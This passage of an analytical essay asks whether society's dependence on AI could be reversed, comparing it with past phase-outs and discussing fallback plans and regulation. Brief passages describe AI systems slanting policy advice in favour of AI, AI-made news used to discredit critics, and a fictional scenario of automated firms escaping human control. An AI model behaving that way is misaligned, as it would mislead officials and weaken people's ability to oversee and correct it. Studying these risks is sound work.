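Italy had a longer interruption. On 31 March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there, restoring it four weeks later. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Searches for tools to get around such blocks also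 increased, so some of the recovery probably came from people who kept using ChatGPT.

In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), the same researchers reached a different result with data on more than 36,000 programmers. After the ban, less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The episode is therefore weak evidence of dependence on AI for programming. It is also dated, because ChatGPT had been public for only four months and programmers used it mainly for questions and short pieces of code. Many now give whole tasks to AI agents, so a similar ban would probably disrupt their work more.

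## Whether dependence on AI would be easier or harder to undo

When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 in June 2026, its users could switch to another model the same day. Giving up AI entirely would be a much bigger change, and no country has tried it. How much people would have to give up depends on what causes the harm.

Suppose a hospital's AI misses tumours on scans from older machines. A better model could fix this, and the hospital would keep the benefits of AI. Now suppose its radiologists have relied on AI for so long that they can no longer read scans themselves. A better model would not restore their skill, and it would give them even less reason to practise.

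Refiners could take the lead out of gasoline and still sell gasoline, but burning coal always produces CO₂. Harm from a faulty AI model is like the harm from lead, because people can remove the fault and keep the product. Harm from relying on AI at all is more like the CO₂, because people can reduce it only by relying on AI less.

Some harms can only be partly fixed. A more efficient model uses less electricity for each task, but people may then give it more tasks. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) reports that this happened at Meta, where electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains.

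### Comparing AI with lead, asbestos, CFCs and fossil fuels

The speed of all four historical withdrawals fits reasonably well with whether people had an affordable substitute and whether some producers stood to gain from limits. The table applies these two features to AI, along with how long the equipment lasts and how many producers there are. The entries are rough judgements.

| | One model | One supplier | AI for one task | AI in general |
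|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Another model | Another supplier, after testing and retraining | People or older software, if still available | None for all its uses |
| Life of what users have built around it | Months | Months to a few years | Years, including staff skills | Decades for power plants and some professions |
| Number of producers | One | One | Several | Many, plus anyone with a downloaded copy |
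| Producers who gain from limits | Rivals | Rivals | Sellers of other methods | Hardly any AI company |

Replacing one AI model with another is usually quick, like changing the gas in a spray can. Changing supplier takes longer, though the Pentagon said it had moved most of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models within months. How hard it is to give up AI for one task depends on whether anyone can still do the task without it. Giving up AI in general would be more like giving up fossil fuels, because so many activities would have to change at once.

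The other two features, who bears the harm and how long it takes to appear, vary from one harm to another. A person who gets bad tax advice from a chatbot pays for the mistake and may discover it within a year. If several banks' models underestimate the same risk, savers who never used AI could lose money years later.

### Why AI may be easier to give up

A coal plant runs for about 45 years, but AI companies often replace their models within months. Most users also pay for AI by subscription or usage, so they own no expensive machine that a ban would make worthless. They may have spent a lot on training staff and testing instructions, but much of that work would carry over to another model.

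Replacements for an AI model also become cheaper to make. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper about whether governments could still restrain AI, cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, if the computing to train a model cost $90 million, the computing to match it two years later would cost $10 million. If a government withdrew a harmful model, other companies could probably afford to match its useful abilities before long.

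Those companies would also have a reason to support the withdrawal. A company with a safer model gains customers when a regulator bans a rival's dangerous one, much as DuPont expected to sell more CFC substitutes once governments restricted CFCs. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also switch it off for everyone at once, whereas asbestos already installed in buildings stays there after a ban.

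The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly enough for society to adapt. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* divides the process into four stages: invention, the making of useful products, early adoption, and adaptation. A language model, for example, is an invention, and a code editor that uses it is a product. Adaptation takes the longest, according to an O'Reilly interview about their view, because whole industries, and sometimes laws, have to change. Electrification followed this pattern. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to rearrange their work around them.

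Evidence from 2026 partly supports this. AI use spread quickly, with about half of American employees using it at least occasionally less than four years after ChatGPT's release. But most executives surveyed still saw no effect on employment or productivity, so most firms had barely begun to adapt.

Firms become dependent on AI mainly when they adapt to it by cutting staff, stopping training and redesigning their work. Slow adaptation therefore makes withdrawal easier, and most firms in 2026 could probably still return to their old methods.

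However, firms would have to adapt again to undo these changes, which might take just as long as making them. A firm that has spent ten years reorganising around AI can't expect to reverse that in six months. Extra time is also useful only if people use it to look for harm. Decades passed with hardly any independent research on leaded gasoline.

Another objection, from the blogger oviliahelens in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, is that a change can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones. Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, notes that the argument does not extend to laws against harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes and lost jobs. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against changing one's view over a single disappointing product. The same caution applies to a single impressive product and to two or three years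 of surveys.

### Why AI may be harder to give up

Before most firms had adopted AI, Critch and Russell (2023) compared it with fossil fuels in *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI. They note that people built the fossil fuel industry and now find it very hard to shut down or even regulate, and they think an AI industry could behave similarly, but much faster. They attribute the difficulty with fossil fuels to oil companies interfering with regulators, which is obstruction rather than dependence. To illustrate dependence, they describe ants that feed on acacia trees, eventually lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up protecting the trees.

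Critch and Russell also tell a fictional story in which people come to depend on AI in this way. Companies adopt software that does their managers' jobs, and those that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another and supply cheap goods to everyone else. People come to rely on these companies for basic needs before they realise that the companies no longer serve human interests. Even in the best ending, shutting them down causes decades of economic disruption. The story has no evidence behind it, but it shows how each company could act sensibly and still help create a system that nobody can safely stop.

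#### Many industries at once

Hospitals, banks, schools and armies are all adopting AI in the same few years, whereas asbestos makers sold to builders and factories, and tetraethyllead was useful only in engines. *Our New Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Robbins and van Wynsberghe, 2022) argues that AI is becoming infrastructure, like the power grid, and applies the idea of carbon lock-in to it. People tend to notice infrastructure only when it fails, so they may not know how much they rely on it. Just as the owner of an old building has to find the asbestos before removing it, a firm that wanted to stop using AI would first have to find it in all the software it buys.

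Their main example is the 2021 Facebook outage, which left many businesses in Ghana unable to operate. Facebook uses AI to sort posts and choose advertisements, but the outage also cut off its pages and messages. The outage is therefore better evidence of dependence on a platform than on AI.

Schön and colleagues warn that when many sectors use the same few AI models, one failure can affect all of them, even sectors that were previously largely unconnected. AI may also prolong other kinds of dependence. An expert they interviewed feared that it would help oil and gas companies stay competitive for longer, as fracking did.

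#### Skills that nobody learns

Doctors and programmers may lose skills by using AI, but people can also stop learning a skill before AI can replace it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment" in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). If students expect AI to read scans in ten years, fewer will train as radiologists now. The resulting shortage gives hospitals a reason to adopt AI sooner, which makes the students' expectation come true.

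Refiners made a similar choice when they put off buying equipment that could raise octane without lead, but they could buy it later from companies that still knew how to make it. Restoring a profession would take years of training and teachers who still had the skill.

#### Rivals who keep using it

A country that gives up AI on its own loses the benefits while its rivals keep them. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this problem for CFCs by restricting trade with countries that did not join.

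That may not be enough for AI, which, unlike CFCs, can give a country a military advantage. A government that suspects a rival of secretly keeping its military AI has a strong reason to keep its own. Barnett still finds some encouragement in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust.

#### Copies that nobody can recall

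Open-weight models are easy to copy and hide. The leading ones take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett, so an ordinary hard drive can hold one. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. Unlike illegal CFC production, copying a file releases nothing into the air that can be measured.

This makes it hard to stop criminals or hostile governments from using a model. It matters less for economic dependence, since most hospitals and banks would obey a ban even if they could secretly break it. Their difficulty would be finding a replacement.

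#### Advice about AI from AI

A government considering limits on AI may use AI to study the question and draft the rules. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI for advice about which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. Officials may have trouble noticing if that advice favours AI.

AI companies could also use their own products to influence the public. Barnett cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics. One website is weak evidence that such efforts work, and the lead industry dominated research on its product for decades without AI. Unlike leaded gasoline, though, AI could itself advise officials on whether to restrict it.

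### Gradual disempowerment

Dependence on lead, asbestos and CFCs made them more expensive to withdraw, but people kept the power to demand their withdrawal. Kulveit and colleagues argue that dependence on AI could also take away that power. This could happen even if each AI system did what its users asked, so better models would not prevent it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people's work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because employers need their work. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Voting matters too, but Kulveit and colleagues think this need for people's work may matter even more.

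If AI did most of the work, companies and governments would need people less. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on taxes and so can be less responsive to their citizens.

A government could solve the economic problem by taxing AI companies and giving the money to everyone else. But this would create a political problem, because citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies that profited from AI could also use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, and so gain still more wealth.

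The early stages of dependence on AI might feel like progress. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do every task. In a milder version of their scenario, people remain rich but have little say in what the economy produces. In the extreme version, people can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

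In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this account includes the forces that speed up the loss of control but leaves out those that would slow it. People organise when they lose their jobs or status. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI, and many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals who may be good at organising. Jedlička imagines two opposing groups, one whose income depends on AI and one that AI has harmed. Conflict between them could slow AI down, reverse its spread in some countries or send it in a direction nobody has predicted.

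History partly supports Jedlička. Unions gave Selikoff the records that exposed the danger of asbestos, and injured workers' lawsuits made the companies pay. But the Luddites, whom Jedlička also mentions, broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812 with little lasting effect.

Kulveit and colleagues could also reply that a strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If so, resistance would be strongest while AI still needed a lot of human help, and people who waited until the harm was obvious might have lost much of their bargaining power. This would be a more severe dilemma of control, because the people who wanted to change the technology would grow weaker as it became harder to change.

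*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that handing tasks to AI does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may still have the right to make the decisions, alternatives to use, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The American government's two orders against Anthropic showed that people had all three in 2026, at least for individual models and suppliers. Neither order required the government to manage without AI, so they are much weaker evidence that it could.

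### Barnett's estimate of what governments could reverse

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on advanced AI. The paper lists 15 developments that could stop governments from restraining AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. These are some of the ratings:

| Development | Could governments reverse it? |
|---|---|
| AI companies gain political influence | Yes |
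| Society comes to depend on AI | With difficulty |
| AI chips spread too widely to track | With difficulty |
| Researchers find ways to train AI with less computing | Almost impossible |
| A company develops a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| A company releases such a model | Almost impossible |

Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause enormous harm or help create another model that could. The ratings make sense because a society with enough money and time can rebuild skills and buy other equipment, but it cannot make researchers forget a discovery. Nobody has found a reliable way to prove that a company has deleted every copy of a model, either.

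Barnett's rating for dependence measures whether governments could stop companies from developing more advanced AI, so it may sound more reassuring than it is. Under the paper's plan, people could keep using existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous. A hospital would keep the AI it already relied on, just as the Montreal Protocol let families keep their refrigerators. Investors who had bet on further progress would lose money, and the public might miss out on new benefits. Barnett does not rate the harder task of giving up existing AI as well.

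The ratings are one researcher's judgements, with no estimates of cost or time. Barnett also expects dependence to make other problems worse. A society that relies on AI has more reason to let companies develop dangerous models, and gives those companies more influence. Dependence, which is only difficult to reverse, could therefore contribute to a problem that is almost impossible to reverse.

### A model of how checking could decline

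People can save time by accepting AI's answers without checking them. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts Arthur's model of competing technologies to argue that this habit could lock in. Arthur gave each buyer a benefit from everyone who had already made the same choice. Hila keeps that benefit and adds the quality of the results:

*U*(*n*) = *P*(*n*) ÷ *C* + *rn*

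Here *n* is the number of people who delegate work to AI without checking it, and *U* is what each of them gets out of it. *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort needed to get them, and *r* is the benefit from each other person who delegates, perhaps through shared tools and ways of working. Hila expects quality to fall as *n* rises, because errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them.

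Suppose, with made-up numbers, that *n* is the percentage of users who delegate. Quality is 100 when nobody does and falls by half a point for each 1% of users who start. The work takes 10 hours, and *r* is 0.1. Each person who delegates then gets

(100 − 0.5*n*) ÷ 10 + 0.1*n* = 10 + 0.05*n*.

This payoff rises from 10 to 15 as delegation spreads from nobody to everybody, even though quality falls by half. Each extra 1% of people who delegate lowers other users' payoff by 0.05 through lower quality but raises it by 0.1 through other benefits.

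Whether people get stuck also depends on what careful users get, and Hila gives no equation for that. Suppose careful work takes 12.5 hours and keeps quality at 100, so that it is worth 8 (100 ÷ 12.5). The outcome depends on who benefits from making the same choice as others:

| Who benefits from others' choices | Result |
|---|---|
| Nobody (*r* = 0) | Delegation spreads to 40% of users, where its payoff has fallen to 8, and stops |
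| Only those who delegate | Everyone delegates and gets 15, which is more than 8 |
| Careful users too, at the same rate | Everyone gets 18 if all are careful and 15 if all delegate, and nobody gains by changing alone |

Falling quality does not cause lock-in by itself. If nobody benefits from others' decisions to delegate, falling quality limits how far delegation spreads. If only those who delegate benefit from others doing the same, they end up better off, although their patients or customers may not. Users are stuck with a worse result only if careful users also lose something when others stop being careful.

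Hila describes the outcome as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each person does better by delegating whatever the others do, but all would do better if everyone were careful. None of the three versions in the table fits this description. In the last one, a person surrounded by careful users does best by being careful too. A prisoner's dilemma could arise if unchecked errors also harmed careful people, such as a researcher who has to rely on other people's faulty papers. Someone would then have to enforce a careful standard, whereas people who only need to coordinate will keep to one once most have adopted it.

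Hila's description and equation are also inconsistent about the early stages. Under the equation's condition, quality falls from the first user, but in the text it can rise until delegation passes some threshold. If the text is right, good early results would be poor evidence that wider use was safe.

The equation also leaves out improvements in AI. A new model that makes fewer errors could raise quality even while people check less, but people may find it harder to stay alert for errors that have become rare. Hila has no data on any of these quantities. The studies of Polish doctors and Turkish students give some evidence that relying on AI weakens skills, but neither tested whether errors spread as more people delegate.

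Besides lock-in, Hila considers it plausible that a lasting minority of careful users might keep standards up, or that institutions might require people to disclose their use of AI and have their work audited.

### Where the comparison with past technologies fails

The possible harms of AI range from wrong diagnoses to the loss of democratic control, and people disagree about which are real. By contrast, scientists could measure lead in children's blood and ozone over Antarctica, and governments knew which product to restrict in each case.

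Those who expect AI to be easier to control can reply that governments don't have to settle all of this at once. The United States banned most CFC sprays years before it gave up CFCs in refrigerators, and a government could likewise ban one harmful use of AI and leave the others alone. Those who expect it to be harder can answer that general dependence may grow out of thousands of uses that each seem harmless, so a regulator who judged them one at a time might approve them all.

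AI may also have much larger benefits than leaded gasoline, which saved refiners a few cents a gallon. If AI prevents many deaths, keeping it despite some harm could be the right choice, and calling that lock-in would be misleading. But larger benefits would also make AI harder to give up if it caused a serious harm that better models could not remove.

A large benefit also doesn't justify keeping the most harmful version. Suppose one AI system brings a hospital $10 million a year in benefits and does $3 million of harm, while another brings $9 million and does $0.5 million. Both are better than no AI, but the second is better than the first by $1.5 million a year. Asbestos prevented fires, but in many buildings mineral wool would have done so too.

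Some harms from AI will probably appear sooner than those of asbestos, which took decades to cause cancer. A faulty program may fail on the day someone installs it, and AI companies can keep records of how people use their models. The American government objected to a suspected flaw in Fable 5 three days after its public release.

Other harms may be harder to trace. Schön and colleagues describe an "attribution problem" with environmental damage, where researchers may be able to measure the total but not how much a particular model or company caused. The same could happen with lost skills or jobs. If a hospital's doctors get worse at reading scans, it may be hard to tell how much of the decline is due to AI, because the hospital's staff, machines and mix of patients may also have changed.

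Dependence on AI would be even harder to undo if everyone used it, because researchers would have no non-users for comparison. Lead posed the same problem, since having it in the body looked natural when everyone did. But Jedlička expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt and regulate AI in different ways and at different speeds. If they do, researchers will be able to compare them, and a country that uses less AI will provide evidence of how well people can manage without it.

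## Ways to keep withdrawal possible

Collingridge advised people to assume that some of their decisions about technology would be mistaken, and to prefer decisions they could easily correct. He did not expect better forecasts to solve the dilemma of control. By his definition, which Croy quotes, a decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does only a little damage, which they can repair quickly and cheaply.

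### What makes a decision easy to correct

Suppose a hospital is buying AI to read scans. Collingridge's advice would affect what it buys and how it uses it:

- *Cheap to correct.* Collingridge called the cost of putting a mistake right its *control cost*. Genus and Stirling explain that when nobody knows this cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because the buyer loses less by abandoning them. The hospital could pay for each scan under a one-year contract instead of buying a ten-year licence.
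- *Quick to correct.* The hospital needs something to switch to, such as a second AI system it has already tested, or radiologists who still read some scans unaided.
- *Easy to monitor.* The hospital needs records of which scans the AI read and what happened to the patients. If radiologists also read a random tenth of the scans without AI, the hospital could compare the results and notice if either the AI or the radiologists got worse.

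Monitoring also requires people who don't work for the supplier. Collingridge used Kehoe's influence over lead research to illustrate how a few experts can dominate a field. Factories and power plants may not have the monitoring yet. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, says that industrial firms are adopting AI faster than they are monitoring the security of their equipment. Lee runs Dragos, which sells this kind of security, but the warning is plausible.

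Collingridge was especially wary of technologies that take a long time to build, come in large units, cost a lot up front and need specialised infrastructure. He found these features in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. Using many small units makes a technology easier to change but loses the savings that come with size. An AI subscription has none of the four features for the user, but the data centres and power plants behind it have most of them.

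He also described a trap in planning electricity supply. Planners expected demand to grow and built extra plants as a precaution. Consumers then used more electricity because it was plentiful, which made the forecast look right. AI could follow the same pattern if companies with spare computing capacity sell it cheaply.

Croy objects that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend without some idea of how likely and how serious the mistakes are. In 1908 nobody could have worked out the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. Some goals, such as finding a treatment for AIDS, are also urgent enough to justify a less flexible approach. Croy therefore recommends making some of the options under development easy to correct, but not necessarily all.

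This is more practical than Collingridge's rule. It also suits AI, because people in 2026 know much more about how AI can fail than carmakers knew about pollution in 1908. Croy makes a similar point about the electric car, whose effects people could predict fairly well in 1990.

### Which tools from earlier phase-outs could work for AI

*Staged limits* could work if regulators set them by use. EPA gave each remaining use of asbestos its own deadline in 2024, and a regulator could start with the AI uses that people can most easily replace. Gradually reducing the total amount of AI would be harder, because AI has no unit comparable to a gram of lead. A regulator could limit computing power, but researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less, so a fixed limit would allow more capable models every year.

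*Tradable allowances* are mostly unsuitable for AI. Refineries could trade lead credits because a gram of lead was much the same whichever refinery added it. AI errors such as a missed tumour and an unfair loan decision are not interchangeable, so it would make no sense to let a careful bank sell a hospital the right to make more errors. Trading could still work for the CO₂ emitted in powering data centres.

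*Time-limited exemptions*, like those for essential uses of CFCs, would probably transfer best to AI. The Pentagon has already allowed them for some uses of Claude. An exemption could cover one task and expire on a set date, so that keeping the AI after that would require a new decision.

*Payment for conversion* could help users who can't afford to switch, as the Montreal Protocol's fund did. It could also win over some of the groups that *Social Control of Technological Risks* blames for obstructing late attempts to control a technology. The money would do the most good if spent on retraining users and buying them new equipment. Compensating AI companies for lost profits would cost far more, and companies that expected compensation would have less reason to avoid risky investments. Even with funding, lost skills would take time to rebuild.

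Letting old equipment wear out, which made it easier to give up leaded gasoline and CFCs, would not work for AI models. A car or a refrigerator eventually breaks down, but a downloaded model can be used as long as somebody has a computer that can run it. A regulator would therefore have to set a date for ending the model's use as well as its sale.

### What current rules and proposals ask for

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, urges governments and companies to prepare now for failures of AI in power, transport and communications. It argues that operators should apply established risk-management methods before AI becomes too expensive to change. It predicts that AI will replace workers gradually, which would leave fewer chances for people to step in or reverse course. It compares this with the 1990s, when utilities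 began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. AI also needs electricity, water and communications, so a failure in either AI or these services could cause the other to fail.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires banks and other financial firms to have an exit plan for any computing service that supports a critical or important function. This would normally include a rented AI model. The firm must test the plan and review it regularly. The plan must identify an alternative and explain how the firm would move its data to another supplier or do the work itself.

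Before signing such a contract, the bank must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace, and whether the bank already depends on that supplier or a closely connected one. The contract must guarantee that the bank gets its data back in an accessible format, and that the supplier continues the service for a transition period while the bank moves. If a supplier has been classed as critical by regulators, they can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend their use of its service or end the contract.

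The transition period helps only if the supplier can keep operating. It would not have helped Fable 5's users, who lost the model on the day of the US government's order. A bank can also meet the exit rules by switching from one AI supplier to another, even if none of its staff could do the work without AI.

Guidance for essential services such as power and water comes closer to preparing for that. *CI Fortify* (2025), from Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, advises operators to prepare to provide critical services for three months with their vital systems cut off from the internet and other networks. They should first list their equipment and what it depends on, then decide which systems are vital and where to disconnect them. Staff would probably have to do some automated steps by hand. The agency's follow-up, *CI Fortify* (2026), gives technical advice,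 including for networks that operators can't physically separate.

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, launched its own version in May 2026, and the American Hospital Association's *CISA announces initiative to bolster critical infrastructure against nation-state cyberattacks* (2026) passed the advice on to hospitals. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA wants operators to be able to work in isolation "for weeks to months". According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, CISA recommends drills as well as written plans. It also warns operators to look for recovery procedures that rely on an outside licensing server, which might be unreachable in a crisis.

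| Preparation | EU rules for financial firms | CI Fortify |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback procedures | Measures to keep the business running | Manual work in place of some automated steps |
| Staff skills | Not specified in the exit rules | Practice in manual operation |
| Data | Supplier must return it in an accessible format | Tested backups kept offline |
| Second supplier | Another supplier, or work done in-house | Spare equipment |
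| Rehearsal | Tests of the exit plan | Drills |
| Legal force | Binding | Advice |

CI Fortify is meant to prepare for cyberattacks, but a utility that could manage for three months without outside connections could also manage without an AI model that another company hosts. The utility might still depend on AI running on its own computers, so a full rehearsal would have to switch that off too.

Firms may also have to prepare for the government to shut down AI systems. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, describes three proposals in the US Congress. The first, the AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026, would force developers to slow, suspend or shut down systems that might cause catastrophic damage. In response, the consultancy Gartner advises companies in *How the New “Kill Switch” Act Demands a New Approach* to design systems that don't depend on one supplier. IT Brew's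 *Should companies plan to switch AI models?* reports similar advice from experts after the suspension of Fable 5. Having more than one supplier would help if the government shut down one company's models, but not if it shut down every company's.

A power to switch off AI does not make users less dependent on it. A government that knew its hospitals couldn't cope without AI might hesitate to use the power even in an emergency. Fallback plans would make the power easier to use.

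### When a manual fallback is worth its cost

Suppose a hospital pays $500,000 a year for extra staff time and a yearly drill so that its radiologists can still read scans without AI. With this fallback, losing AI would cost the hospital $2 million in delays and overtime. Without the fallback, the hospital would have to cancel operations and recruit staff, which would cost $12 million, or $10 million more. These figures are made up, but a power company could make the same calculation.

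The fallback saves $10 million if a withdrawal happens, so it pays for itself when

chance of a withdrawal each year × $10 million > $500,000,

which means when the chance is above 5%, or about one withdrawal every 20 years.

| Chance of a withdrawal each year | Expected saving per year | Gain or loss after paying for the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100,000 | $400,000 loss |
| 5% | $500,000 | None |
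| 10% | $1 million | $500,000 gain |

The relevant risk is that every AI system that could read the scans becomes unavailable for long enough to cause these losses. If one model became unavailable for three weeks, as Fable 5 did, the hospital would lose much less because it could use another.

Whether the fallback is worth having also depends on who bears the loss. Suppose it would also save patients and neighbouring hospitals $10 million in a withdrawal. It would then save society $20 million in total and be worth having if the annual chance of withdrawal were above 2.5%. If the chance were 4%, society would expect to save $800,000 a year, but the hospital would expect to save only $400,000, which is less than the fallback costs, and could sensibly drop it. This is the same problem as external harm, and a government could address it by requiring the fallback or by paying the hospital a little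 over $100,000 a year to keep it.

### Objections to fallback plans

The hospital may pay for a fallback that no longer works. If lost skill explains the results from the Polish clinics, a fallback that nobody practises could become unreliable within three months. If the hospital's fallback worked only half the time, it would save an average of $5 million per withdrawal and would be worth paying for only if the chance of a withdrawal were above 10%.

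Regular practice without the AI would help, but it might harm patients if the AI reads scans better than the radiologists do. Radiologists could instead record their own reading before looking at the AI's. They would keep practising and patients would benefit from both readings, though this would take up some of the time that AI was supposed to save.

A second supplier is cheaper than a manual fallback but covers fewer kinds of failure. Suppose a hospital has two AI suppliers, and each has a 10% chance of being unavailable when needed. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that both are unavailable is 1%. But if half of each supplier's failures come from something that affects both, such as a shared data centre or a government order, the chance is more than 5%. A second supplier also doesn't help if every model has the same harmful fault.

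Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, raised a similar concern after the Fable 5 suspension. He compared over-reliance on a few AI models with the risks that built up in the financial system before 2008, as Stan (2026) reports in *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*.

Another objection is that preparing for withdrawal could delay useful AI. If an AI system would save a hospital $400,000 a year, but a rule required the hospital to spend $500,000 on a fallback, the hospital wouldn't buy the system. If the system never had to be withdrawn, patients there would have missed its benefits for nothing.

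This is a good reason to require fallbacks only where failure would be serious. The EU applies its exit rules only to services that support critical or important functions, and the Australian guidance tells operators to put critical services first even if other services suffer for a while. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* reports that CISA also asks operators to identify their most critical customers, such as the military. A fallback for only those customers would cost less than one for everybody.

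Pendleton and colleagues think investment in AI is strong enough to bear the cost of precautions. That may be true of large AI companies, but a small hospital has much less money to spare. On the other hand, a hospital might be more willing to try AI if it knew it could easily stop.

### Do the plans work?

The Australian Signals Directorate says that tested plans for isolating and rebuilding systems "drastically" reduce recovery time and financial losses, but it gives no figures. It also cites the 2021 attack on the Colonial Pipeline, the largest refined-fuel pipeline in the United States. After hackers broke into the company's office computers, the company shut down 8,850 kilometres of pipeline as a precaution, and parts of the East Coast ran short of fuel for a week. The case is a good reason to be able to run vital equipment separately, but it does not show how well a company with such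 a plan would have done.

There is better evidence that people can switch AI models than that they can work without AI. Fable 5's users and the Pentagon could both turn to other AI, so neither case tested whether people could still do the work themselves.

A hospital could test its dependence on AI by having its radiology department work without it for a day every few months, with the AI checking the results afterwards to protect patients. If the radiologists became slower or missed more abnormalities each time, the hospital would know that its dependence was growing, and would still have experienced radiologists to train the others.
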